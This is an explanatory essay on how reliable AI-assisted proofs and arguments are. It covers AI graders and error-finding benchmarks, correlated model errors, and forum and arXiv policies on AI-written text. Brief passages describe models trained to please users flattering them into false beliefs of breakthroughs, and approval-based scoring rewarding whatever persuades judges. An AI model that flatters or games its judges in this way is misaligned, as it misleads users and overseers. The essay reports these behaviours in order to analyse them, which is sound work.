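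Every theorem in the original argument is correct. Lean would accept a formal proof of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result, and a citation checker would find their book. The mistakes are in the claims that connect the mathematics to the conclusion, similar to the mistake in First Proof of citing real papers for the wrong lemma. Shah's objection appeared ten years after Omohundro's paper and Thornley's fifteen years after it, although the economist Robert Aumann had published a theory of utility without completeness in 1962. So careful people who cared about the subject repeated an argument with an unacknowledged premise for years. One case doesn't establish an error rate for human philosophy, but it suggests that "as reliable as published human arguments" would be a modest standard. A model asked to explain AI risk has also been trained on many statements of this argument, which often present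 it as settled.

### Will philosophy lag behind?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI safety, thinks that more data may not be enough to close the gap between mathematics and philosophy. Developers can train a model to do whatever they can score. They can score a proof with Lean's kernel and a prediction with an experiment, but nobody can write down what makes a piece of philosophy good. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai considers several accounts of what philosophers do and finds that none of them explains why their methods work, when they do. In one account, he compares philosophy to a computer that may keep revising its output forever. It may eventually settle on the right answer, but it gives no signal that it has finished.

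If he is right, AI could make people much faster at inventing technologies and persuading each other without making them any better at deciding what to do. Scoring philosophy by human approval wouldn't solve this, because it rewards whatever convinces the judges, as it did in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

Cooper and colleagues' dataset is a direct attempt to address this worry. If experts can rate arguments consistently, developers can train models on those ratings even without a theory of good philosophy. The results so far are mixed. Better models were better judges, which is evidence against a large lag. But the extra reasoning that had helped so much in mathematics barely helped here, as one would expect from Dai's argument. Experts could also agree on ratings that are wrong. If similar raters had scored the argument about sure losses in 2010, many of them might have given it high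 marks.

Another answer to Dai is that human philosophers have no specification of good philosophy either. They learn by reading, arguing and getting corrected, and a model trained on the record of this could pick up the same habits. This seems plausible for ordinary competence, such as spotting an equivocation or a missing premise. The answer is less reassuring for new questions, because the record contains little about them and people's own habits have not been tested on them.

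A more cautious reply, close to Paul Christiano's writing on AI assistants that stay under human control, is that AI systems could keep people safe and informed while people take as long as they need to think about philosophical questions, without having to settle those questions themselves. Any lag would then matter less, provided that people postpone the decisions that depend on philosophy. Many of those decisions can't be postponed, since someone has to decide now what an AI system should do when its users' values conflict. And people would presumably consult the same assistants while they think, and these can produce 37 claims in a quarter of an hour for listeners who can barely tell which ones are accurate.

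## How well referees and models catch errors

A reviewer can accept a wrong argument (a false pass) or reject a correct one (a false rejection). A reviewer can avoid one of these mistakes entirely by passing or rejecting everything, so a single accuracy score can hide a useless reviewer. To measure both rates, researchers need arguments whose faults they already know, either because experts have marked the arguments or because someone put the errors in on purpose.

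### AI graders and university proofs

In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) compared AI graders with human experts on late undergraduate and early graduate mathematics. They reworded 272 problems from textbooks and qualifying exams and had five models write more than 1,300 proofs. Forty-eight experts spent over 1,000 hours marking the proofs from 0 to 1. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. A proof passed if it scored at least 0.9, which allows gaps in the writing but not in the logic. Seven models then graded the same proofs.

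| Grader | Proofs passed | Wrong proofs passed | Correct proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 67.7% | – | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | about 9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | about 2% |

"Wrong" means that the experts failed the proof. The two approximate figures are calculated from the other columns. Even GPT-5.2 Pro, the strongest grader overall, passed more than a third of the proofs the experts had failed.

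DeepSeek-V3's overall pass rate is the closest to the experts', but only because its mistakes partly cancel out. Out of every 100 proofs, it passed about 13 wrong ones and rejected about 8 correct ones, so it disagreed with the experts on about one proof in five.

The direction of the error depended on the subject. In combinatorics, where a proof often has to construct an object, Llama's scores averaged 0.36 higher than the experts'. In complex analysis, DeepSeek and Grok 4 scored proofs about 0.15 lower than the experts did, apparently because the models penalized proofs for leaving out standard steps that experts allow authors to skip. Llama and Qwen 2.5 Max also gave slightly higher scores to proofs with more mathematical typesetting, but GPT-5.2 Pro did not.

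These graders date from late 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the proofs were easier to grade than research, because the problems were standard and the graders had a rubric for each one.

### Olympiad solutions with known damage

Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, made 48 flawed solutions by altering correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. For each one, they chose a target mark out of 7 and introduced flaws into the parts of the proof that earn the missing points, for instance by applying a lemma without justifying it. Two experts then marked the flawed solutions.

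The measure of agreement was quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance. It weights a gap of four marks sixteen times as heavily as a gap of one. The two experts' marks had a kappa of 0.76. They were identical 58 per cent of the time and within one mark of each other 85 per cent of the time.

Even with a reference solution and the official marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70, the level that some education researchers accept for automated marking. Without them, the best score was 0.53. A referee of a new theorem also has no reference solution or marking scheme.

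Asking the same model 16 times and taking the most common mark helped only slightly. Ospanov and colleagues improved the marking more with a different method. The model writes a defence of every possible mark from 0 to 7, then repeatedly judges which defence is fairest, with more attempts going to the promising ones. Gemini 3 Pro's agreement rose from 0.45 to 0.63. But the method compares each defence with the reference solution, so it can't be used on new research.

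Human markers don't always agree either. *GTBench* (Nader, Aljabea and colleagues, 2026) reports kappa scores from 0.48 to 0.83 between pairs of human graders on 11 graduate problems in graph theory. The First Proof referees split between pass and fail on only one solution in 39. They had more time, and it is probably easier to agree on whether a proof works than on how much partial credit it deserves.

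### Errors planted in research papers

A research paper is much longer than an exam answer, and the reviewer has to find the error before judging it. In *FLAWS*, Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025) tested how well models find such errors. They took papers accepted at a leading machine-learning conference and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite passages so that a central claim no longer held. After they filtered out trivial changes, 713 altered papers remained. Each model tested then listed the passages it judged most likely to contain the error.

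GPT-5 did best. The first ten passages it picked included the planted error 39.1 per cent of the time, and the first three included it 19.2 per cent of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro found only 19.8 per cent of the errors with ten picks, although it had written most of them itself.

Newer systems find more errors. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted false claims, altered formulas, faulty reasoning and experimental errors in papers from eight subject areas. GPT-5.5 found 59.8 per cent of them when given a single prompt and 71.6 per cent when used in OpenAIReview, a program that checks one passage at a time against a running summary of the paper's definitions and assumptions. The summary helped most with faulty reasoning, where the relevant passages may be many pages apart.

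In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. GPT-5.5 again did best, finding 71. But it made 512 comments, or about 51 per paper, whereas the models in *FLAWS* had only ten guesses, so the rise from 39 to 71 per cent doesn't measure progress alone. Litvak also didn't check how many of the other comments were right. Users of OpenAIReview mostly liked its comments, and Nguyen and colleagues found that the users' complaints were mainly about false alarms and nitpicking.

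Seven of the 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. For example, Litvak had deleted one paper's statement that its authors had reported all their measures. Omissions matter in mathematics too, since a theorem can become false without one of its conditions. But in that case there is often a counterexample to find, whereas an unreported measurement may leave no trace in the text.

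Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. For a more realistic test, researchers at Google used 29 errors in equations and proofs from 26 mathematics and computer science papers, all serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. One call to Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2 per cent, while Google's Paper Assistant Tool, which uses the same model, found 89.7 per cent (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026, *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*). The tool divides a paper into sections, uses more computation on the difficult ones, and combines the section reports. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single call accepted a false claim, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

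That is the best result so far on real mathematical errors, but it comes from the tool's developers and includes no count of false alarms. The corrections and retractions were also public, so a model could have been trained on them, and the tool's last stage can search the web.

Alexis Akira Toda got worse results with four published papers in economic theory, each containing an error he had helped identify or correct. Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026) quotes his finding that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance". With that guidance, ChatGPT Pro sometimes constructed counterexamples and corrected proofs. Oppenheim had likewise found that the models identified the flaw in Hsu's physics paper only after he pointed them to it.

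Changing a model's instructions can make it stricter, but it then rejects more correct work. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that prompts tuned to find errors led small models to reject up to 37.3 per cent of correct proofs.

### Judging a solution by what it helps to solve

All these graders judge an argument by reading it, so a well-written wrong argument may fool them. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, propose a test that doesn't depend on a grader's opinion. They give a model the proposed solution as a worked example, then ask it related questions whose answers they know. If the solution is right, its method should help the model answer them.

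Suppose a model reads a "proof" that every increasing sequence converges, and then has to decide whether 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … has a finite sum. The running totals increase, so the false theorem implies that the sum is finite, when it is actually infinite. A correct proof, which requires the sequence to be bounded, would prompt the model to check whether the totals stay below some fixed number, which they don't.

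The score of a candidate solution C is the model's success rate on the related questions:

U(C) = correct answers to related questions / attempts at them

One of the problems reduces to counting the left cells, which are certain subsets of a large symmetry group. The correct count is 11,504. One wrong solution follows the right plan but gets 170 because it equates the number of left cells with the number of irreducible representations. A model that copied this assumption would also get the wrong answer to a related question about the corresponding count in another group.

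Faculty members wrote 70 such problems and one or two variants of each. For each original problem, Son and colleagues collected nine model-written solutions, four correct and five wrong, so a random choice would be right 44 per cent of the time. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B graded the solutions directly, its top choice was correct 67.2 per cent of the time. When each solution was instead scored by how well it helped the model solve the variants, the top-scoring solution was correct 76.3 per cent of the time. Son and colleagues repeated the direct grading 64 times to make the comparison fair. The advantage was smaller for the 20B version of the model, at 74.6 per cent against 72.1 per cent for direct grading.

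The method only ranks solutions against each other, so if all nine are wrong, it still puts one first. A solution with a sound approach and one fatal error may also score well, because the score depends on how well the approach carries over to related questions. Someone has to write those questions, and they need short, checkable answers. Son and colleagues paid about $600 for each problem with its variants and solutions. It may be impossible to write such questions for a conceptual argument, such as one about what counts as harm.

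### What AI checkers find in human work

AI checkers have now examined enough papers written by people to give some idea of how many mistakes people make. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal. It looked only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, invalid derivations and numbers that contradict a table. One model call proposed mistakes and a second tried to remove false alarms. The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and at least one in 99.2 per cent of the papers.

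The researchers examined 316 of these reports themselves and confirmed 263, or 83.2 per cent. They also planted 90 errors in altered copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60 per cent of them. If both rates held across the whole collection, the average paper would contain about 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.6, or 6.5, real mistakes. This estimate is rough because planted errors may differ from natural ones and the 316 reports came from papers with at least one potentially serious flag.

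Most of the mistakes were minor, but the checker flagged something potentially serious in 24 to 36 per cent of papers, depending on where they had appeared. One paper that peer reviewers had accepted claimed that its method always gives different outputs for different networks. The proof started from two networks with the same combined output and concluded that their end points matched one by one. That conclusion didn't follow, because the combined output didn't record which end point each value came from.

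In November 2025, Google offered its Paper Assistant Tool to authors preparing to submit to STOC, a leading conference on the theory of computing. *Gemini-backed Paper Assistant Tool provides automated feedback for theoretical computer scientists* (Cohen-Addad and Woodruff, 2025) reports that authors had opted in for over 80 per cent of the papers submitted by the end of the experiment. Of the 124 authors who answered a survey, 97 per cent said they would use the tool again, and 11.6 per cent, or about 14, said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix. At ICML, a machine-learning conference with less emphasis on proofs, 35.4 per cent of 733 respondents reported such an error.

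These authors were experts who presumably believed their proofs. Vijay Vazirani wrote that the tool had found "a subtle though fatal bug in my algorithm". As Jayaram and colleagues point out, referees rarely check STOC proofs in full, so some of these errors would probably have reached print. But we can't estimate the field's error rate from the survey, because authors may have been more likely to answer if the tool had found a serious error in their paper, and nobody knows how many errors it missed.

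Only 55.8 per cent of the STOC respondents described the feedback as mostly or entirely factual. Authors often complained that the tool had marked a correct argument as wrong. They could tolerate these mistakes because they knew their own proofs well enough to dismiss a false objection, which an editor from another field could not do as easily.

AI checkers have also caught errors in celebrated work. Two cryptographers announced a way to build very short proofs that a computation is correct, based on the standard assumption that a problem called LWE is hard. A few days later they reported a bug they couldn't fix, and later withdrew the main claim. The security firm zkSecurity writes on its blog that the bug was found using Gemini.

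### How often published mathematics is wrong

Comparing AI-written proofs with the human literature would help, but few people have counted the errors in that literature. The essay *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* finds "little known beyond anecdotes" about how often published proofs are wrong.

The most quoted figure comes from reviews of 84 published papers that George Bergman, an algebraist at Berkeley and a careful reader, wrote for Mathematical Reviews. Lamport (2019), in *Errors in Proofs*, went through those reviews and judged that 28 of them, a third, reported an error in a proof or a result. In 11 papers (13 per cent), a result itself was wrong. Two of the first eight of these were wrong because they relied on other papers in which Bergman had found mistakes.

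Lamport, a computer scientist, had said in earlier talks that a third of published papers contain incorrect *theorems*, and he wrote the page to correct that claim. He also warns that the papers all come from Bergman's specialty and that separating an error from a typo requires guessing what the author believed. Still, Bergman's figure is probably closer to the real error rate than any count of retractions, because Bergman read the papers.

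Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) give a newer count from one of the field's top journals in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*. They wrote the statements of the main theorems of 50 recent papers in Lean by hand, reviewed the results, and then had Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol look for mistakes. In seven papers, the models found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption. One theorem, for example, bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log ℓ, which fails when ℓ = 1 because log 1 is 0. The missing assumption was that ℓ is at least 2.

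Nearly all of the seven slips were trivial, and the intended theorems still hold. The 14 per cent rate covers only slips in the statements, not errors in the proofs, and the team mostly chose papers whose theorems were easy to state in Lean. The models also found mistakes in 11 of the team's own Lean statements, which specialists had already checked in depth, and this is the more striking figure for the quality of review.

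Automated scans can cover far more papers, but with less certainty about each. In *From Euler to Today*, Rivin (2025) reports on a scan of over 65,000 papers, with error rates ranging from 3.6 to 13.6 per cent across areas of mathematics. A checker's flag isn't a confirmed error, though, and one in six flags from Bianchi and colleagues' checker was wrong.

Language models don't have to catch many errors to match ordinary peer review. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the organisers had inserted. Conference reviewers have little time and also have to judge novelty, writing and experiments, so this result is little evidence of what a specialist could find with several days and a single question. It does suggest that peer review is weak evidence that anyone has checked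 a proof.

### How much a passed check is worth

The likelihood that an argument is correct after passing a check depends on how often the checker accepts incorrect arguments, how often it rejects correct ones, and what share of the arguments were correct to begin with.

Suppose a share q of the arguments is correct, and that the checker passes correct arguments with probability a and wrong ones with probability b. The correct arguments that pass make up qa of the total, and the wrong ones that pass make up (1 − q)b. The chance that an argument is correct, given that it passed, is therefore

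qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

For illustration, take q = 0.3, a = 0.9 and b = 0.2, and start with 1,000 arguments:

| Checks passed | Correct arguments left | Wrong arguments left | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| One | 270 | 140 | 66% |
| Two independent checks | 243 | 28 | 90% |
| Two checks, the second repeating the first one's verdicts | 270 | 140 | 66% |

These numbers are invented, but the starting point is close to the 31.5 per cent of Aletheia's answers to the Erdős problems that mathematicians judged technically correct.

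The formula is simpler with odds. A pass multiplies the odds that an argument is correct by a/b, which is 4.5 in this example. For GPT-5.2 Pro on the university proofs, a was about 0.91 and b was 0.38, so a pass multiplied the odds by only 2.4. If 30 per cent of the arguments were correct, about 51 per cent of those it passed would be correct. For Llama 4 Maverick the multiplier was 1.3, which is hardly better than no check. Nobody has measured a and b for current models on research-level proofs, and both rates probably change with the subject and the length of the argument.

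Extra checks also reject more correct arguments. In the example, two independent checks remove 96 per cent of the wrong arguments but reject 57 of the 300 correct ones.

The reliability of a rejection depends just as much on the share of arguments that are correct to begin with. When that share is 30 per cent (q = 0.3), the first check rejects 560 wrong arguments and 30 correct ones, so 95 per cent of its rejections are right. If the same check is applied to 1,000 papers of which 950 are correct, it rejects 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 correct ones, so only 30 per cent of its rejections are right. Authors who submit careful work may therefore find that most rejections are false alarms, even when the checker works very well on a model's raw output.

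### When checkers share their mistakes

The 90 per cent in the table assumes that the two checkers err independently, so that the second passes only 20 per cent of the wrong arguments the first passed. If it passed 60 per cent of them, the share correct after two passes would be 74 per cent. Independence is a strong assumption, because wrong arguments that get past one model are likely to be the plausible ones.

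Researchers have mostly looked outside mathematics when testing whether different models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared hundreds of models and found that pairs often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3 per cent of the questions right, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

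The loss of information can be put as a number. If k judges have errors with an average correlation of φ, they carry about as much evidence as

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent judges, a formula that *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) applies to panels of language models. With φ = 0 this is k, and with φ = 1 it is 1. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.2. At that correlation, no panel of any size is worth more than about five independent judges. Changing the model family, the style of prompt or the random seed used in training did not remove the shared errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) likewise found that the best single judge beat the panel.

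But pooling models did help in the tests with planted errors. Litvak found that all the systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors, while the best single system caught 71. Rerunning the same model caught no new ones. Nguyen and colleagues raised their result from 71.6 to 83.3 per cent by combining six models.

These findings are consistent because when one model spots a real error that several others miss, a vote overrules that model, but a pooled list of objections still includes the error. On the questions about Colombian law, at least one of the 15 models had the right answer 98.4 per cent of the time, but the vote didn't show which one.

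Pooling objections from several models produces a longer list with more false alarms, so someone has to check it. In mathematics this can be quick, because a counterexample or a cited theorem that doesn't establish what the proof needs takes far less time to confirm than to find. Once confirmed, either one shows that the proof fails, no matter how many models approved it. Several models are therefore more useful for raising specific objections than for voting on whether a proof is correct.

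If none of the checkers objects, the formula for shared errors applies again. Hsu's flawed paper had passed checks by models from several companies. A second check helps most when it could fail for different reasons from the first. After a model has approved the prose, such a check could be a Lean proof, a numerical test or a specialist's reading.

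## What forums, archives and journals require of AI-assisted work

Most readers rely on the people who run sites and journals to keep bad arguments out, and since 2025 many of those people have written rules about language models. Alignment theory is a hard case for such rules because much of it appears on web forums that have no peer review. Shah, Thornley, and Wentworth and Lorell all posted their essays about coherence and goals on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI.

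### LessWrong: vouching, then labelling

In March 2025 the moderators of LessWrong barred first-time writers from using any AI text. Established writers could use it if they added significant value and vouched for everything in the result. As a rough guide, the moderators told them to spend at least a minute on every 50 words, and to leave out anything they couldn't verify or didn't understand. The essayist Gwern had similarly suggested in *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy* that anyone who posts a model's answer should first check that its references exist and support what it claims.

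At a minute per 50 words, a 3,000-word post takes an hour. That is long enough to notice a paragraph you disagree with, but checking a proof may take longer. First Proof's specialists had a couple of days to check a short one.

LessWrong's moderators had also told writers to avoid "the stereotypical writing style of an AI assistant". They later admitted that this amounted to a ban on AI text, which they had enforced mostly on newcomers and inconsistently on everyone else. Early in 2026 they replaced it with the current rules, which require writers to put AI text in a labelled block that names the model. This applies to anything a model wrote, even if a person edited it, and to anything a person wrote that a model substantially rewrote. Human writing that a model only lightly edited needs no label. Newcomers can use the blocks too, but the moderators warn that they will probably reject a first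 post made up mostly of them.

The moderators' reason is that a post should be its author's testimony. If a reader asks why the author is so confident of a claim, the author should have an answer, and should not discover on rereading that a model wrote the sentence or edited out a qualification. One moderator added that forum posts are full of phrases like "I was surprised by X", which are false if nobody was surprised. Another cared more about filler. In his view, people who post something also vouch that each sentence is worth reading, and they break that promise if they include a model's filler, even when it is accurate.

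LessWrong's rule covers only the wording of a post. A writer who gets the facts, examples or central argument from a model but writes the text themselves needs no label, so an argument can appear there as ordinary human writing even if a model supplied the main idea and most of the steps.

Some commenters thought this was the wrong way round, and one pointed to a post about solar storms that the moderators had picked out for wider attention. Its author had used a model for research. A reader later showed the post to an expert and reported that "the plasma physics in this post is mostly wrong". The moderator who had defended the choice then conceded that the post contained more errors than he would have wanted, but he still thought that its main thesis was fine and that most objections to using a model for the research were misplaced. In a separate thread, another commenter compared careless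 use of a model to ordinary bad research, which people could already do with a search engine. That is fair, but it means that a label on the wording wouldn't have helped here.

### Advice for people who think they have made a discovery

Moderators see many newcomers who believe that they and a chatbot have solved a major problem. *So You Think You've Awoken ChatGPT*, a LessWrong essay from July 2025, explained how a model trained to please its users can lead them to believe this. In September, another essay, *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real* by eggsyntax, advised them to give only the work to a different model in a fresh conversation and ask for a critical assessment. If the idea survives, they should turn it into a hypothesis that an experiment could refute.

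The fresh conversation is an easy precaution against flattery. It can also help people who know the field: one commenter on LessWrong's 2025 policy had asked a model what a typical alignment researcher would think of his draft, and reported that the post "is now much better and remains unpublished". But the second model's approval is weak evidence that the work is sound. Three leading models missed the flaw in Hsu's physics paper until Oppenheim showed them where to look. The experiment is the better check, but there usually isn't one that can test a conceptual argument.

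### Why disclosure failed on the EA Forum

The EA Forum, where members of the effective altruism movement discuss AI risk and other causes, first tried self-reporting. From 7 May 2026, authors had to state at the top of a post if a model had written much of it. Tremlett and Francis (2026), in *EA Forum LLM-use policy*, explain why the moderators dropped the rule after eight weeks. People who had used AI only for research, or not at all, added unnecessary disclosures, while low-effort AI posts opened with a statement that the author had substantially edited the text and endorsed it. Readers could learn very little from the disclosures because careful and careless authors wrote much the same thing.

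The notice's position also drew criticism. Owen Cotton-Barratt commented that a warning at the top implies something is wrong with the post, and that authors might work in a way that avoids the warning even if it made their posts worse. Tremlett replied that he had partly intended this, to slightly discourage authors from letting AI write the final draft, and that he expected few posts to suffer.

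Since 3 July, the Forum has scanned every post with Pangram, a commercial AI-text detector, and either labelled it "Partly AI-written", "Mostly AI-written" or "~Entirely AI Written" or left it unlabelled. The moderators set the thresholds so that some posts with a little AI text go unlabelled. Comments get no label. Authors can see their label before publishing by saving a draft, so anyone who wants to avoid the label can keep rephrasing until it disappears.

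### How well detectors work

Both forums now depend on detection software, and neither has published error rates for it. Tremlett and Francis call the detector Pangram "remarkably accurate", based on cases where moderators used it to decide whether an author should have disclosed AI use. LessWrong's software automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold, and the moderators announced that they would lower it and apply it to established users too.

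Text written with substantial help from a model can still score zero on LessWrong's detector. In an exchange under LessWrong's announcement, Neel Nanda, who researches the inner workings of models, said that he dictates a rough draft, gives Gemini the recording with samples of his earlier writing, and edits the result. He listed four well-known posts that he thought he would have had to label because the help had been substantial. All four scored 0.0. The moderators were happy with that, because Nanda stood behind every claim.

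Another commenter who worked in a similar way at first said he saw no drop in quality. He later found the cleaned-up transcripts "basically useless" to anyone but himself and rewrote nearly every sentence by hand. He blamed his dictation more than the model.

Few figures exist on how often detectors wrongly flag human writing. One critic of LessWrong's policy cites a 2025 study in which another detector, GPTZero, gave human-written essays an average 14.75 per cent chance of being AI-written. An average score doesn't show how many human authors a site would wrongly reject, and the study used models that are now long out of date. LessWrong accepted 507 posts in February 2026. At that volume, if a detector wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human writing, the site would lose about five legitimate posts a month.

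We also don't know how many posts the detector rejects. Software made the vast majority of LessWrong's rejections for AI writing, but a critic who searched the site's public moderation log counted only those a moderator had made personally. He found about 12 in six months and concluded that the problem was small.

### arXiv: bans and quotas

arXiv, the archive where most mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review, has tightened its rules three times in a year. In autumn 2025 its computer science section stopped taking review articles and position papers that had not already passed peer review. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that language models make papers "fast and easy to write", especially those without new results. According to The Decoder, such papers had never officially been an accepted type, and moderators had let them in at their discretion.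 Ordinary research papers were unaffected. The change matters for alignment theory, because a purely conceptual paper about AI risk may well count as a position paper.

In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked AI output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the computer science section, said that authors take full responsibility for a paper's contents, "irrespective of how the contents were generated" (quoted in FlowingData, 2026). According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence of hallucinatory AI generation", such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction from the model to fill in the real numbers. A section chair must confirm each ban, and authors can appeal.

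A study cited by The Next Web found at least one invented reference in one paper in 2,828 in 2023, and in one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. That is a tenfold rise, but still only about 0.4 per cent of papers. Far more papers must contain real references that don't support the claim, since more than half of the solutions in First Proof's second batch had missing or faulty references. The ban doesn't cover those papers, and it may not catch many of the ones with invented references either. In Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’*, the research integrity campaigner Anna Abalkina welcomes the measure but says that science has "a lot of rules but not so many enforcement mechanisms".

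Since 1 October 2026, arXiv has let each person submit at most two papers a month, in any field. Rejected papers count towards the limit. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation. arXiv received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. 闻乐 (2026) reports for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that submissions to the AI category grew more than sixfold in those two years. arXiv also complained of thin papers and of "salami" papers, in which authors split one piece of work into several.

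The limit had no visible effect on total submissions in its first month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October, 4.4 per cent more than in September. Doubling in two years means growing about 3 per cent a month, so growth didn't slow. One month is little to go on, and most authors never submit three papers in a month anyway. The limit also applies only to the person who submits, so co-authors can take turns, as the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed.

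A single submitter posting two manuscripts a month would need thirty years to post all 722 of OpenAI's. OpenAI put them online itself, as any company can.

### SocArXiv, the Leiden Declaration and journals

SocArXiv, a much smaller archive for the social sciences, went further. Cohen (2026), its director, explains that from November 2025 it turned away papers about AI for roughly three months, to relieve its moderators and give them time to write a policy. The resulting *AI Policy* (2026), dated 8 March, allows authors to use models for translation, copy-editing, data analysis and literature searches if they disclose it, but not to use whole paragraphs that a model generated. SocArXiv also refuses some work whoever wrote it, including "proposed framework" papers that make big claims with little support.

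Moderators there look for warning signs such as fanciful equations, grand theories that merge several others into a new "paradigm", many short sections with bullet points, and untestable claims. Most of these signs concern a paper's content, but they would also count against some good theory, because conceptual arguments are usually untestable and often propose a framework. A lot therefore depends on the moderators' judgement. The policy states that they won't apply it mechanically. It also predicts that models will train on the published rules and produce papers that comply with the letter of them.

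The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026), a statement of principles for mathematicians, asks authors to disclose their tools, give precise references and supply formal proofs where feasible. Responsibility for correctness and for citing earlier work stays "exclusively with the human authors". The declaration also asks them to search actively for the sources of a model's ideas, which Stephen Miller accused OpenAI of failing to do. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

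The declaration is not binding, but it suggests rules that organisations could impose. They might require a human description of the central argument, insist on formal verification "when appropriate", or ask for outside review before submission. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis would easily meet the second requirement but fail the first, because it has no prose version.

Journals mostly regulate authorship. In 2023 Springer Nature, which publishes the mathematics journal *Inventiones Mathematicae* and the philosophy journal *Synthese*, ruled that a language model can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. It also required researchers to document their use of language models. *Philosophy & Public Affairs* treated Goldstein's article, mostly written by Claude, as an experiment. Disclosure rules don't replace refereeing, and the *Journal of Medical Ethics*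 still had to retract an article with invented references.

### Which failures the rules can catch

Nearly all these rules cover who wrote the text, whether the author has taken responsibility for it, or how many papers one person may submit. Only a few directly address whether the argument is correct.

| Rule | Failures it can catch | Failures it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and detectors (LessWrong, EA Forum) | undeclared AI prose | every error of reasoning, and AI arguments that a person has reworded |
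| Ban for unchecked output (arXiv) | invented citations, leftover chatbot notes | real citations that don't support the step |
| Author must vouch (LessWrong, arXiv, Leiden) | errors the author is able to find | errors the author can't see |
| Monthly limit (arXiv) | none directly, though moderators may gain time | all of them |
| Prior peer review (arXiv, for position papers) | whatever the referees notice | whatever they don't |
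| Formal proof "when appropriate" (Leiden) | false steps and smuggled premises in a theorem | wrong formal statements, overclaims, conceptual arguments |

Most of these rules would have done little to prevent the error in Hsu's paper. He was an expert and took responsibility for the paper, it passed peer review, and its fatal flaw was a criterion that he could have written up entirely in his own words. Most of the construction in Zhou's refutation of Connes's conjecture came from models, yet no one has reported an error in it.

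Brad West and Nick Laing disagreed on the EA Forum about drawing the line at drafting. West thought it odd, since someone can follow a model's bad reasoning and retell it in their own words, while a careful author can check the reasoning and let the model phrase it. Laing replied that he wanted to know whether he was talking to a person. He wrote that readers can judge an argument for themselves but can't tell from the text whose words they are reading. He is right that only a label can tell them, but he is too optimistic about their ability to judge arguments, since wrong proofs often get past readers who have days to check them.

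Labels are still indirectly useful for choosing what to read. A reader with limited time can reasonably choose a post whose author worked through every sentence, because at least one person has probably understood the argument. How much this helps depends on how well authorship still predicts understanding, which nobody has measured.

### Do the rules keep out good automated research?

One critic on LessWrong argued that, because of the labels, people doing automated alignment research must not only do good work but also persuade others to read something marked as AI-written, which is an unrelated skill. He asked why anyone would spend weeks guiding a model towards a serious result if the site groups it with low-quality posts. He noted that academics were already using models to produce papers in other fields, and that the people best at this might not have a reputation on the forum. He suggested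 letting trusted users skip the label and lose the privilege if they abused it. Others proposed a separate section for AI-written posts.

The moderators answered that the new rules are looser than the old ones, which had banned most AI text, and that they don't limit the use of models for research. They argued that if a result is good, an expert can verify it and write it up with little work compared with producing it. They also didn't trust authors to judge their own AI-assisted prose, because even respected users had misjudged theirs. Anyone could still ask a moderator for an exemption before posting. The moderators urged the critic to read the rejected posts before claiming that unlabelled AI text would improve the site.

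The moderators have the stronger argument when there is only one result to check, since this takes an expert only a few days and the check is worth having anyway. Their case is weaker when there are hundreds of results and few experts, or when the author is an outsider whom no expert will help. They also assumed that models couldn't yet do useful alignment research at a reasonable cost without an expert. They wrote that early in 2026, before the year's major AI proofs, and it may not stay true for the mathematical part of the field.

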